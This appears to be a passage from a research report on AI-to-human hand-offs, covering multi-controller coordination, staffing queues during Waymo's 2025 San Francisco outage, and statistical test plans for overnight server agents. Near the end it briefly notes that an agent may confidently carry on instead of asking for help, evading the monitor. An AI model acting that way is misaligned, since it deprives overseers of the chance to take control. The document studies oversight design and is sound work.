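Every row applies to all three cases, but hardly any entry would be correct in another column. For each case, designers have to measure delays and skills again, work out how much harm delays and mistakes cause, and find out which states people can recover from. Takeover times differ between simulators and real roads even when the task is nominally the same.

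A list this broad would fit almost any task, so fitting three is only weak evidence in its favour. It is useful mainly for finding gaps. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act specifies the time budget but not the information, and the principles in *Agentic Metacognition* do the reverse. A designer who had worked only on cars would probably leave out the last row.

The order of the steps carries over less well. The robot in *ARC-2* puts its patient down before it calls an operator, whereas a car at speed has to call the driver first. An engineer whose disks are already full might take control at once and read the message later. In all three cases, though, it seems that the system should keep control until the receiver has accepted it or the fallback has begun. This rule assumes that the system still works and cooperates.

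### Several receivers at once

In Critch and Krueger's air traffic control example, the first difficulty is that everyone has to be ready. If each of six controllers has a 99% chance of being ready within two minutes, and their delays are independent, the chance that all six are ready in time is 0.99⁶, or about 94%. The team therefore fails about 6% of the time, compared with 1% for a single controller. To bring the team's failure rate down to 1%, each controller would need about a 99.8% chance of being ready in time.

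The controllers then have to agree who does what. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height, each in a different controller's area. They will miss each other if only one climbs, but will stay on course to collide if neither climbs or both climb by the same amount. Each controller might understand the situation perfectly and choose a reasonable action, and the two actions together could still lead to a collision. If each chose by tossing a coin, they would leave the aircraft on course to collide half the time.

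This is a *coordination problem*, which means there is more than one good joint plan and each person's best action depends on what the others do. A better message to each controller doesn't solve it, because neither is missing information about the aircraft. They need to agree on a plan, and there are several ways to arrange that.

A standing rule could assign each controller a fixed area and specify which of two aircraft climbs. This takes no time in an emergency, but it leaves an area uncovered if one of the six controllers is absent. A supervisor could instead divide the work among whoever is present, which takes six conversations rather than the 15 possible between pairs of controllers. But everyone then depends on one person, and if each conversation takes 20 seconds, the last controller waits two minutes. The AI could also propose the division, since it has every aircraft's position,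 but it would need an up-to-date record of who is on duty.

The AI could instead hand over one area at a time and keep controlling traffic in the rest. At two minutes each, six areas would take 12 minutes. This works only if the AI can still control traffic for that long. For most of that time, people and the AI also have to coordinate across the boundaries between their areas.

Acceptance also changes when there is more than one receiver. A read-back to the AI is enough for one, but each of six controllers also has to know that the others have accepted, or someone may try to cover an area that already has a controller. Bishop and colleagues draw here on the theory of common ground, which treats communication as a joint effort to establish what everyone knows that everyone knows. A shared screen that shows who holds each area can establish this, but six private messages can't.

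Software teams face a slower version of the same problem. If the server agent wakes the engineer and a database specialist together, she might restore the midnight backup while he is moving the unread orders to the spare disk. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, use the term "authority confusion" for unclear boundaries of responsibility between people and AI systems. People can be just as unclear about the boundaries between themselves, as the engineer and the specialist are here. Paging her first, and him only if she doesn't answer, avoids most of this but makes the wait longer.

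### What other fields have carried across

High-risk industries have been improving hand-offs between people for decades, so they might already have shown how well one method works in different settings. Bishop and colleagues describe a review by Clark and colleagues that covers healthcare, aviation, energy and other such industries and catalogues nineteen techniques. This range suggests that the industries share the problem, but not that they share a solution. Even the mnemonics SBAR and PRAWNS cover different kinds of information.

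The written handover sheet has spread to more kinds of work than any other handover procedure. Case studies by Bosua and Venkitachalam, which Bishop and colleagues also summarise, found it to be the most common aid in industries including manufacturing and customer service. Workplaces without one reported repeated work, and a chief executive complained that employees solved the same problems again on each shift. A standard form therefore seems to suit different kinds of work, though case studies can't show how much it helps, and each workplace still has to decide what goes on it.

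To make that decision systematically, Rosario and colleagues used a statistical network to work out which facts about an industrial process most affect the incoming worker's awareness. The outgoing worker can then mention those facts first. The same calculation could apply to a hospital ward or a database. But the researchers had to list the possible facts by hand, and Bishop and colleagues think this limits the method in less structured work.

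Comparing fields is also hard because they have no common measure. Hospitals usually judge a hand-off programme by later medical errors, as the I-PASS study did. One validated questionnaire, the 14-item Handover Evaluation Scale, measures how good staff think their hand-offs are. A company could not use either method to find out whether its engineers receive better hand-offs than a hospital's doctors do.

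Research on people and AI has also begun to compare fields. Ahmed and colleagues sort problems reported in areas such as healthcare, journalism and defence into six groups, including misplaced trust, mental overload and loss of skill. They find the same groups across fields, though the importance of each group varies. However, they synthesise existing literature rather than run a test, and broad categories recur more easily than specific ones. The six groups give a designer in a new field a reasonable list of problems to look for, but no reason to expect a remedy from another field to work.

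### When many systems share a few people

A driver is responsible for one car, but a company with hundreds of agents or thousands of driverless taxis will usually have a small team that answers requests from all of them. A request may then have to wait even if everyone on the team is awake and skilled.

Suppose the systems make 100 requests an hour at random times, each takes a person three minutes on average, and eight people are on duty. The work would keep *a* = 100 × 3/60 = 5 people busy on average, out of *c* = 8. A standard formula from telephone engineering, called Erlang C, gives the share of requests that have to wait:

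P(wait) = *X* / (*X* + *Y*), where *X* = (*a*ᶜ/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*) and *Y* = Σ *a*ᵏ/*k*! for *k* from 0 to *c* − 1.

Here *X* is 25.8 and *Y* is 128.6, so about 17% of requests wait. The average wait over all requests is

P(wait) × 3 minutes / (*c* − *a*),

which is about 10 seconds. The few requests that do wait take a minute on average to reach someone. This looks like a well-staffed team.

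Now suppose a power cut affects every system at once and multiplies requests by ten, to 1,000 an hour. Eight people can answer 160 an hour, so the queue grows by 840 in each hour of the power cut. If the power cut lasts one hour and requests then return to normal, the team can work through only 60 queued requests an hour and needs 14 hours to clear the backlog.

The team's average figures would not have revealed this risk, because one such hour in a year raises the average only from 100 requests an hour to 100.1. The formula would not have predicted it either, because it assumes that each system gets into difficulty independently of the others. Under that assumption, even 150 requests in an hour would happen less than once in 50 years. A ratio of staff to systems therefore shows only how the team copes on an ordinary day. To prepare for surges, a designer has to list events that could make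 many systems request help at once, such as a power cut, a faulty update or an error in a shared map, and work out the load for each.

Hiring enough people for the surge is expensive. Keeping the share of requests that wait near 17% during the surge would take about 59 people, and an average of 54 of them would be idle in an ordinary hour. It is usually cheaper to reduce the number of questions or to have a fallback that can last for hours without an answer.

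### Driverless taxis in a power cut

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, ran into this problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At a dark traffic light, its cars are designed to stop and take turns with other drivers, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

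Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that signals began to go dark at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, and Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later. In the example above, 770 requests would pile up in that time. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the count includes stops for ordinary traffic and other reasons, so it isn't a count of unanswered requests. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to be the number of stops, not vehicles.

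Most of these requests were deferrals, since a worker answered one question and the car kept driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that its remote staff only advise and that the car can reject their suggestions. Control did pass to people in the 63 or more cases where someone had to retrieve a vehicle by hand. SFCTA reports that a police officer, firefighter or other first responder did this in at least two of those cases, so a question that nobody answers in time can lead to a hand-off to someone outside the company.

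The other lines of help had the same weakness. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Some of Waymo's own facilities had lost power that afternoon. Multiplying the chance of a slow answer by the chance of a busy hotline would have underestimated the risk of both happening together, because the calculation treats the two as unrelated.

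Stopping also became less safe as more cars did it. SFCTA counts at least three stopped cars that hindered emergency services, including one that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) notes that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. The probability that a fallback works, *F* in the formula for a recoverable state, therefore depends on how many other systems are falling back at the same time.

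The robotics expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's explanation is consistent with this. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The cars, the junctions and the remote workers' job were all familiar, so a procedure can evidently fail to generalise just because the fleet has grown or the outage is larger.

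Waymo has since changed when its cars ask for help more than it has changed its staffing. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now sets off an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo director saying that cars at dark lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This is the right kind of remedy when many requests have the same cause, because one human decision replaces hundreds.

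It also means that one mistake can affect hundreds of cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office that is critical of the industry, cites federal investigators' finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information. Marking a blackout also doesn't help with other kinds of failure. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze at once in Wuhan, trapping some passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026).

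### What the staffing figures can and can't tell

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of them are in the United States and half in the Philippines. The fleet has since passed 3,800, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*. Waymo may have added staff too.

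Whether one worker for 43 cars is enough depends on how often the cars request help. If each request took three minutes, 70 people could answer 1,400 an hour, enough for 3,000 cars only if each car requested help less than about once every two hours. All seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often this happens. Several did disclose the delay in their connections, typically 100 to 300 milliseconds each way. This delay matters if a person steers the car remotely, as Tesla's staff may do at up to 10 miles per hour, but it is tiny compared with the time a car in a queue waits for a free worker.

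Rules about response times address the problem more directly than rules about ratios would, because a company can meet a ratio and still leave callers on hold. California's new regulations, announced in April in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. These limits will be informative if regulators check them on the worst days of the year, because a yearly average would almost completely hide an evening like 20 December.

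### What would count as evidence of generality

Machine-learning researchers test whether a program has learned something general by trying it on data they kept back during training. Designers could test a hand-off procedure in the same way, by checking whether it succeeds in a field they didn't use to develop it. For example, they could develop the procedure on cars and servers, write down its steps, and only then try it on air traffic control.

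A fair test would let the designers take some local measurements, because nobody expects a driver's takeover time to fit a controller. But if they could change anything, every procedure would pass, so the test would fix in advance which steps must stay the same, which quantities the designers may measure, and how many practice hand-offs they may use to measure them. Human receivers would take over a running task, and the measure of success would be whether the task stayed safe. The test would also compare the procedure with the method that specialists in the new field already use, since a general procedure that is much worse than the local one is of little use.

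Success in one field would not prove much, because a procedure that works in only half of all fields would pass a single test half of the time. If researchers chose the fields at random, such a procedure would pass five tests in a row only about 3% of the time. In practice they would probably choose fields that resemble the ones they know, so testing a field that breaks an assumption, for example by having several receivers or a shared team, matters more than testing many fields.

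No study appears to have run such a test for hand-offs from AI to people. The nearest results cover parts of the problem. In the deferral experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju and by Trinh and colleagues, training carried over to new kinds of task, but only a simulated person answered. I-PASS has spread from children's wards to orthopaedic surgery, but those fields are closely related.

As an easier first step, Critch and Krueger suggested trying a hand-off method across a large suite of simulated tasks of the kind researchers use to train AI systems. That could cover dozens of settings in a week and would quickly eliminate methods that work in only one. But AI systems would stand in for the people receiving control, so even passing in every setting wouldn't show how a method works with six people who have to agree.

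## How to test a hand-off procedure before deployment

A hand-off succeeds if the task ends safely. For the car, that means the driver has passed the roadworks or the car has stopped somewhere safe. For the server agent, it means the shop is taking orders the next morning and no data has disappeared. A test therefore has to continue well after control changes hands and include receivers who are slow, tired or unprepared.

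An average success rate can hide a condition in which hand-offs often fail. Suppose 80% of an agent's hand-offs happen by day, when 99.5% end safely, and the rest happen at night, when 90% end safely. The overall rate is 97.6%, but a company that tests only in office hours will measure 99.5%. The pass mark should therefore apply to each condition separately.

### What doesn't count as a pass

Liang and colleagues describe two ways that researchers time a driver's response. Some measure the time until the first physical sign of readiness, such as hands returning to the wheel, and others measure the time until the first deliberate steering or braking. Two of the studies in the review found that the time to physical readiness hardly varies between situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex. A test that measures only that time would give nearly the same result for an easy takeover and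 a very hard one.

A person can also be present without being ready. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that drive themselves on motorways, requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available. The car must have detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking or a conscious head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Someone reading a book also blinks and moves their head, so the check can detect a driver who has fallen asleep but can't show that a driver who is reading could deal with a closed lane.

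Signed approvals are even weaker evidence, because an engineer who approves everything unread produces the same paperwork as one who checks carefully. Wilson and colleagues point out that companies can also benefit legally from naming a human. Some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so adding a person to the process can remove those rights. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has and whether anyone has evidence of it. Planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, would provide some evidence.

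A hand-off procedure can also fail when each of its parts has passed its own test. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) recommends evaluating systems end to end, because interactions between parts can produce behaviour that no single part has. The alert, the engineer and the fallback may each work well alone, but if the fallback starts while the engineer is halfway through a repair, the two can undo each other's changes.

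### Tests without people

A formal check explores every possible order of events in a model of the procedure and reports any that breaks a stated rule. One useful rule is that exactly one party controls the servers at any moment. Suppose the agent pages the engineer at 03:00 and will close the shop at 05:30 if nobody has taken over. She accepts one second before the deadline, but her message takes two seconds to arrive. By then the agent has begun to close the shop, while she believes she is in charge.

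If acceptances were spread evenly over those two and a half hours, only one in 4,500 would fall into the two-second gap. Drills would probably never find it, but a formal check of a small model could find it quickly. The check covers only what is in the model, so it can prove that the agent always gives the engineer 40 minutes, but not that she will understand the problem in that time.

Simulated humans can respond late and make mistakes, and a company can run them through a million hand-offs overnight. This makes them useful for comparing designs and finding dangerous combinations, such as a slow engineer and a disk that fills unusually fast. The company can then test those combinations with real people.

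Running many simulations can give a false impression of precision. If 50 of a million simulated hand-offs fail, the failure rate for simulated engineers is very close to one in 20,000. But suppose one real hand-off in 50 fails because the engineer misunderstands what restoring the backup would do, and the simulation doesn't represent what engineers believe. The real failure rate is then about 400 times higher, and more runs would not reveal it.

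The AI stand-ins that Critch and Krueger proposed for early prototypes need to include different models, because AI models also vary as receivers. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 52.1% of the tasks when it had structured notes, while Kimi K2 did so on only 36.5%. A company that tested its hand-off with only the strongest model would overestimate how well the procedure works even for AI receivers. There is also no reason to think that models differ from one another in the same ways people do.

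Tests with people can follow the example of how the benchmark was built. Li and colleagues tried 1,130 candidate tasks, and in some trials they gave a model only the final request, without the earlier history. They kept 739 tasks, in part because those required the history. A company testing a hand-off message should similarly run some trials without the message. If engineers do just as well in those trials, either the problem is too easy or the message isn't helping.

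AI stand-ins are most useful for finding major faults with little effort, such as a message that leaves out which servers have moved. If the receiver will be a backup AI system, that system can take the test itself, so no stand-in is needed.

### People in simulators and drills

Simulators let people make mistakes that would otherwise kill someone or destroy a company's data. The 737 MAX crashes showed that a simulation has to reproduce the whole emergency, including all the other alarms that the fault would set off. For the server agent, that means simulating angry customer messages and a colleague asking for updates, as well as the error itself.

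Participants in takeover studies know that they will be asked to take over. In the study behind the adaptive driver model, each person took over 32 times in about two hours, or about once every four minutes. A driver on an ordinary motorway might go for weeks without a request. Such studies can compare two alerts fairly well, but they probably underestimate how unprepared people are in daily use.

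Unannounced drills are more realistic. Engineers agree that a drill may happen at some point in the next six months, then return to their normal work. One night the usual pager goes off, and an engineer finds a failed migration on a realistic copy of the company's systems. Some software companies already break their own systems deliberately to practise recovering from faults, so the idea isn't new to participants.

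Drills produce results slowly and disrupt people's sleep. A company that drills each of its 20 engineers every three months will collect 80 results a year. Frequent drills also make people better at hand-offs, which is a benefit, but the results then apply only as long as the company keeps up the drills. An engineer who had a drill last month no longer represents someone who hasn't seen a failed migration in a year.

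After the drills, the company runs a limited release, in which the agent does real work on a few systems that the company can do without for a night. Only this stage has the real mixture of faults, people and distractions. It produces few hand-offs, though, and the company also has to look for hand-offs that should have happened but didn't. A monitor that records only the agent's requests for help will miss cases where the agent confidently carried on instead of asking. A small release also can't show what happens when hundreds of agents need help at once, so the company has to simulate that surge separately.

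### Keeping the tester's human models private

A developer who knows exactly how the tester's simulated human behaves can tailor the hand-off to that behavior. For example, if the simulated engineer always reads only the first two sentences of a message, the developer could pass the test by putting all the warnings there, even though real engineers often skip straight to the suggested command.

Critch and Krueger suggest that an independent testing institution might keep its models of people private and use them for regulatory checks. They compare a developer who has the models to a student who knows the exam questions in advance and so doesn't have to learn the rest of the course. They list the loss of this kind of testing among the possible harms of publishing detailed models of people.

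If a tester keeps its model of the human secret, outsiders can't find the model's errors, so a tester with a poor model might reject good procedures and approve dangerous ones for years. Developers can also learn about a hidden model by submitting many versions of a procedure and noting which ones pass. To make this harder, the tester could limit the number of submissions and report only broad reasons for a failure. To let outsiders check its work, it could publish old models once it has replaced them. It could also publish how well each model predicted the behaviour of real people, without revealing the model.

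Developers still need models of human behavior to design the hand-off. The proposal requires only that the tester's models differ from theirs. Models of one person reacting to one kind of alarm are already public, so the tester would have to use newer data or different situations. Testing with people who have never seen the procedure removes the need for secret models, but it costs far more per trial.

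### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose that each hand-off ends safely with probability *p*, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* safe hand-offs in a row is *pⁿ*. If all *n* trials succeed, we can reject at 95% confidence every value of *p* that would have made this less than 5% likely. The lowest value left is

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

With 20 trials and no failures, this is 0.861, so the company can claim only that about 86% of hand-offs end safely. The table shows how many trials stronger claims need.

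| Safe hand-offs claimed, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20 | 32 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good procedures. A procedure that is safe 99.9% of the time has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. A company that wants to allow one failure should decide this beforehand and run 473 trials.

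Repeated trials on the same people give less information than the same number of trials on different people. Suppose that 20 engineers each take part in 15 trials and all 300 succeed. If success depended entirely on the engineer, the 300 trials would give only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the company could again claim only 86%. The effective number of trials is usually somewhere between 20 and 300. A common rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 79 independent ones, which supports a claim of about 96%.

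Repeating the drill also removes the surprise. Suppose, again with invented figures, that engineers fail 5% of the time on their first drill and 1% of the time afterwards. Over 15 drills each, the average failure rate would be about 1.3%. The company should report the first drill separately, because people will be similarly surprised in most real hand-offs.

Random recruitment may miss the people most likely to fail a hand-off. If one engineer in 100 sleeps through the pager, a random group of 20 has an 82% chance of including none of them. Testers can deliberately recruit heavy sleepers, new staff and people just back from leave, then weight the results by how common each group is. They also have to choose faults deliberately and weight those results by how common each fault is, because the dangerous ones may occur naturally only once every few years.

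A good fallback can reduce the number of human trials. Suppose an engineer takes over in time in all of 59 drills, and the fallback works in all of 299 automated tests. The company can claim that at most 5% of hand-offs get no timely answer, and that at most 1% of fallbacks fail. Multiplying these limits shows that at most 0.05% of hand-offs end badly because nobody answered in time. Showing this with drills alone would take about 5,990 of them. Each of the first two limits has 95% confidence, so confidence in both is at least 90%.

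Multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and a single network fault could cause both. The calculation also omits cases where the engineer answers promptly but restores the wrong backup, because the fallback won't run then. Only trials with people can show how often that happens.

### What regulators and industries already require

UN Regulation No. 157 requires a car that is handing control back to its driver to allow enough time for a safe transition, keep driving during it, and make its request to take over more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop itself, unless it has a severe fault.

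For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before reaching it. At 130 kilometres per hour, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at the regulation's normal braking limit of 4 metres per second squared. Unless it slows down earlier, it must therefore make the request at least 520 metres before the exit. For events the regulation classes as unplanned, such as roadworks, the car must make the request as soon as it detects them, which may leave less than ten seconds.

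Manufacturers must demonstrate all this through an audit, track tests and road tests. The four- and ten-second periods are easy to measure, but the paragraphs on transition demands don't specify what share of drivers must take over safely, so what counts as "sufficient time" remains a matter of judgement.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the UN's new rules for fully automated driving require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing in a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. The summary quotes a meeting report that describes the drafts as relying more on this argument, safety management and monitoring in use than on strict pass or fail criteria. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that simulators and other test environments must meet strict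 credibility standards, and that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

This is sensible for systems too varied for a single test, but the quality of a hand-off test then depends heavily on what the manufacturer puts in its safety case and how hard the authority questions it. When the forum adopted the rules, FIA said that a vehicle's ability to drive does not ensure that an everyday driver can operate it safely. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs covers interactions between the system and its users but adds no new obligations.

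The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. Under one of the two agreements involved, manufacturers can sell vehicles made in one member country in the others without further checks, so a weak test in one country could put drivers in many countries at risk.

Vehicle safety engineers have a test that covers what the driver achieves as well as how the car behaves. ISO 26262, the industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, classifies faults by the share of drivers who could avoid harm. A fault is "normally controllable" if at least 90% could. As evidence, the standard accepts an industry method with 20 valid trials per scenario, all of which must succeed. According to the standard, this shows only that about 85% of drivers could avoid harm. Showing 90% would take 29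 trials, all successful.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) calls for testing whole operating crews on realistic emergencies in a simulator of the complete control room. The participants should resemble the plant's real operators, and should not have helped design the control room or been chosen for their skill. The scenarios should not be mostly familiar or likely to end well. These rules would transfer well to hand-offs from AI, especially where several controllers receive control together. However, few crews are available, so the method is better at exposing serious weaknesses than at proving a low failure rate.

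For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Participants use the final design under realistic conditions, and the testers observe every task where a mistake could cause serious harm. Fifteen successes in 15 attempts would support a claimed success rate of only 82% at 95% confidence, but the test is meant to find problems with the design. The manufacturer has to investigate each mistake and near miss, find its cause, and decide whether a design change would prevent it. A small study of this kind is a good first stage for testing hand-offs because it can find problems such as a confusing sentence in the hand-off message before the company spends months on drills.

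### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice problems, and remain aware of the tendency to trust its output too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, and to use a stop button or similar procedure to halt the system "in a safe state".

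That last requirement is close to Critch and Krueger's idea of a safe shutdown, but a state can be safe to stop in without being recoverable.

The 2026 amendments postponed these duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

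Article 14 doesn't require a developer to test whether people can take over, but Article 9 requires testing before a high-risk system goes on sale, against measures and probability thresholds that the developer has set in advance. One measure could be the share of unprepared people who bring the task to a safe end, but neither article requires it. Wilson and colleagues consider the legal meaning of effective oversight complex and not yet clear. A developer might therefore try to comply with a stop button, a manual and a training course.

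Neither of the two main examples clearly falls under Article 14. Vehicle approval law governs the car. An online shop's server agent is probably not high-risk, though a server agent used as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure could be.

### A test plan for the overnight agent

The plan below combines the methods above and is not an established protocol. It assumes that the developer of the server agent sells it to several companies and can recruit engineers from all of them, because few companies have enough engineers on their own.

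1. **State the claim.** For example: "When the agent hands over at night, at least 95% of hand-offs end with the shop working by morning and no orders lost." This requires 59 engineers with one surprise drill each and no failures.
2. **Remove the obvious faults.** Check the rules for passing control formally, then run the procedure with simulated engineers and several different AI stand-ins. Test the fallback at least 299 times without anyone answering. Then watch about 15 engineers use the procedure, and rewrite whatever confuses them.
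3. **Inject faults into a realistic copy of the system.** Include the incompatible database formats, a disk that fills faster than usual and a missing approval. In some trials, the agent's explanation should be wrong. In others, the agent should receive no clear sign of the fault, which tests the trigger. Run some migrations without a fault to count needless calls.
4. **Use engineers who did not follow the run.** They should be on call in the normal way, at home and at night, and should not know the date. The group should include new staff and people who have not moved a database by hand for a year. Nobody who worked on the agent should take part.
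5. **Stage a surge.** On one night, several agents should call the same engineer and her deputy at once.
6. **Release gradually.** Start with systems that the company can restore within an hour, and have somebody review the runs in which the agent did not ask for help.

The measures have to separate a good result from a lucky or merely quick one.

| Measure | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| State of the servers and orders the next morning | Whether the hand-off succeeded |
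| Time from the page to a correct explanation of the fault | Whether the engineer understood it while there was still time |
| Actions that nobody can undo | How close a successful drill came to disaster |
| Moments with no party, or two, in control | Whether acceptance worked |
| What the engineer reported, compared with what she did | Whether a correct read-back led to correct action |
| Result when nobody answered | Whether the fallback worked |

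The people who score the drills should not know which version of the procedure the engineer received.

To protect people, an observer should end a drill at once if it affects real customers, if a real emergency needs the engineer, or if she asks to stop. Managers should not see individual results, since engineers who fear for their jobs will behave differently.

The second kind guards against wrongly concluding that the procedure is safe. The developer fixes the number of drills in advance. If an engineer loses orders in a drill, the developer stops, corrects the cause and starts counting again from zero with people who have not seen the procedure. The developer should also publish the abandoned rounds, because repeated attempts make a pass by chance more likely. A procedure that is safe only 90% of the time has a 12% chance of passing a round of 20 drills. Over five rounds with no real improvement,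 the chance of at least one pass is almost half.

### Testing again after an upgrade

Horvitz and colleagues recommend that developers document when a system will need new tests, such as when it moves to a different setting or can learn while in use. The server agent needs new tests whenever its developer replaces the underlying model, because the old model's safety record doesn't apply to the new one.

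A developer that upgrades every few months can't repeat 59 night-time drills each time, but it can repeat all the automated tests within days and run a shorter round of drills with 20 engineers. If the upgrade has reduced the share of safe hand-offs from 99% to 80%, there is a 98.8% chance that at least one of the 20 drills will fail. If the share has fallen only to 95%, the chance is 64%. A short round is therefore likely to catch a disastrous upgrade, but passing it isn't enough evidence to support the original claim again.

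Until the developer has finished the full round of tests, it can limit what the new model may do while no engineer is awake. It could let the model move only one server at a time, or make only changes that the old fallback can undo. These limits are easier to justify than assuming the old test results still apply.

No AI developer appears to have published a test like this for a software agent, in which unprepared people take over a running task and the testers count how many tasks end safely. Anthropic's figures on interruptions come from people already working with the agent, and Li and colleagues' benchmark uses only AI systems as receivers.
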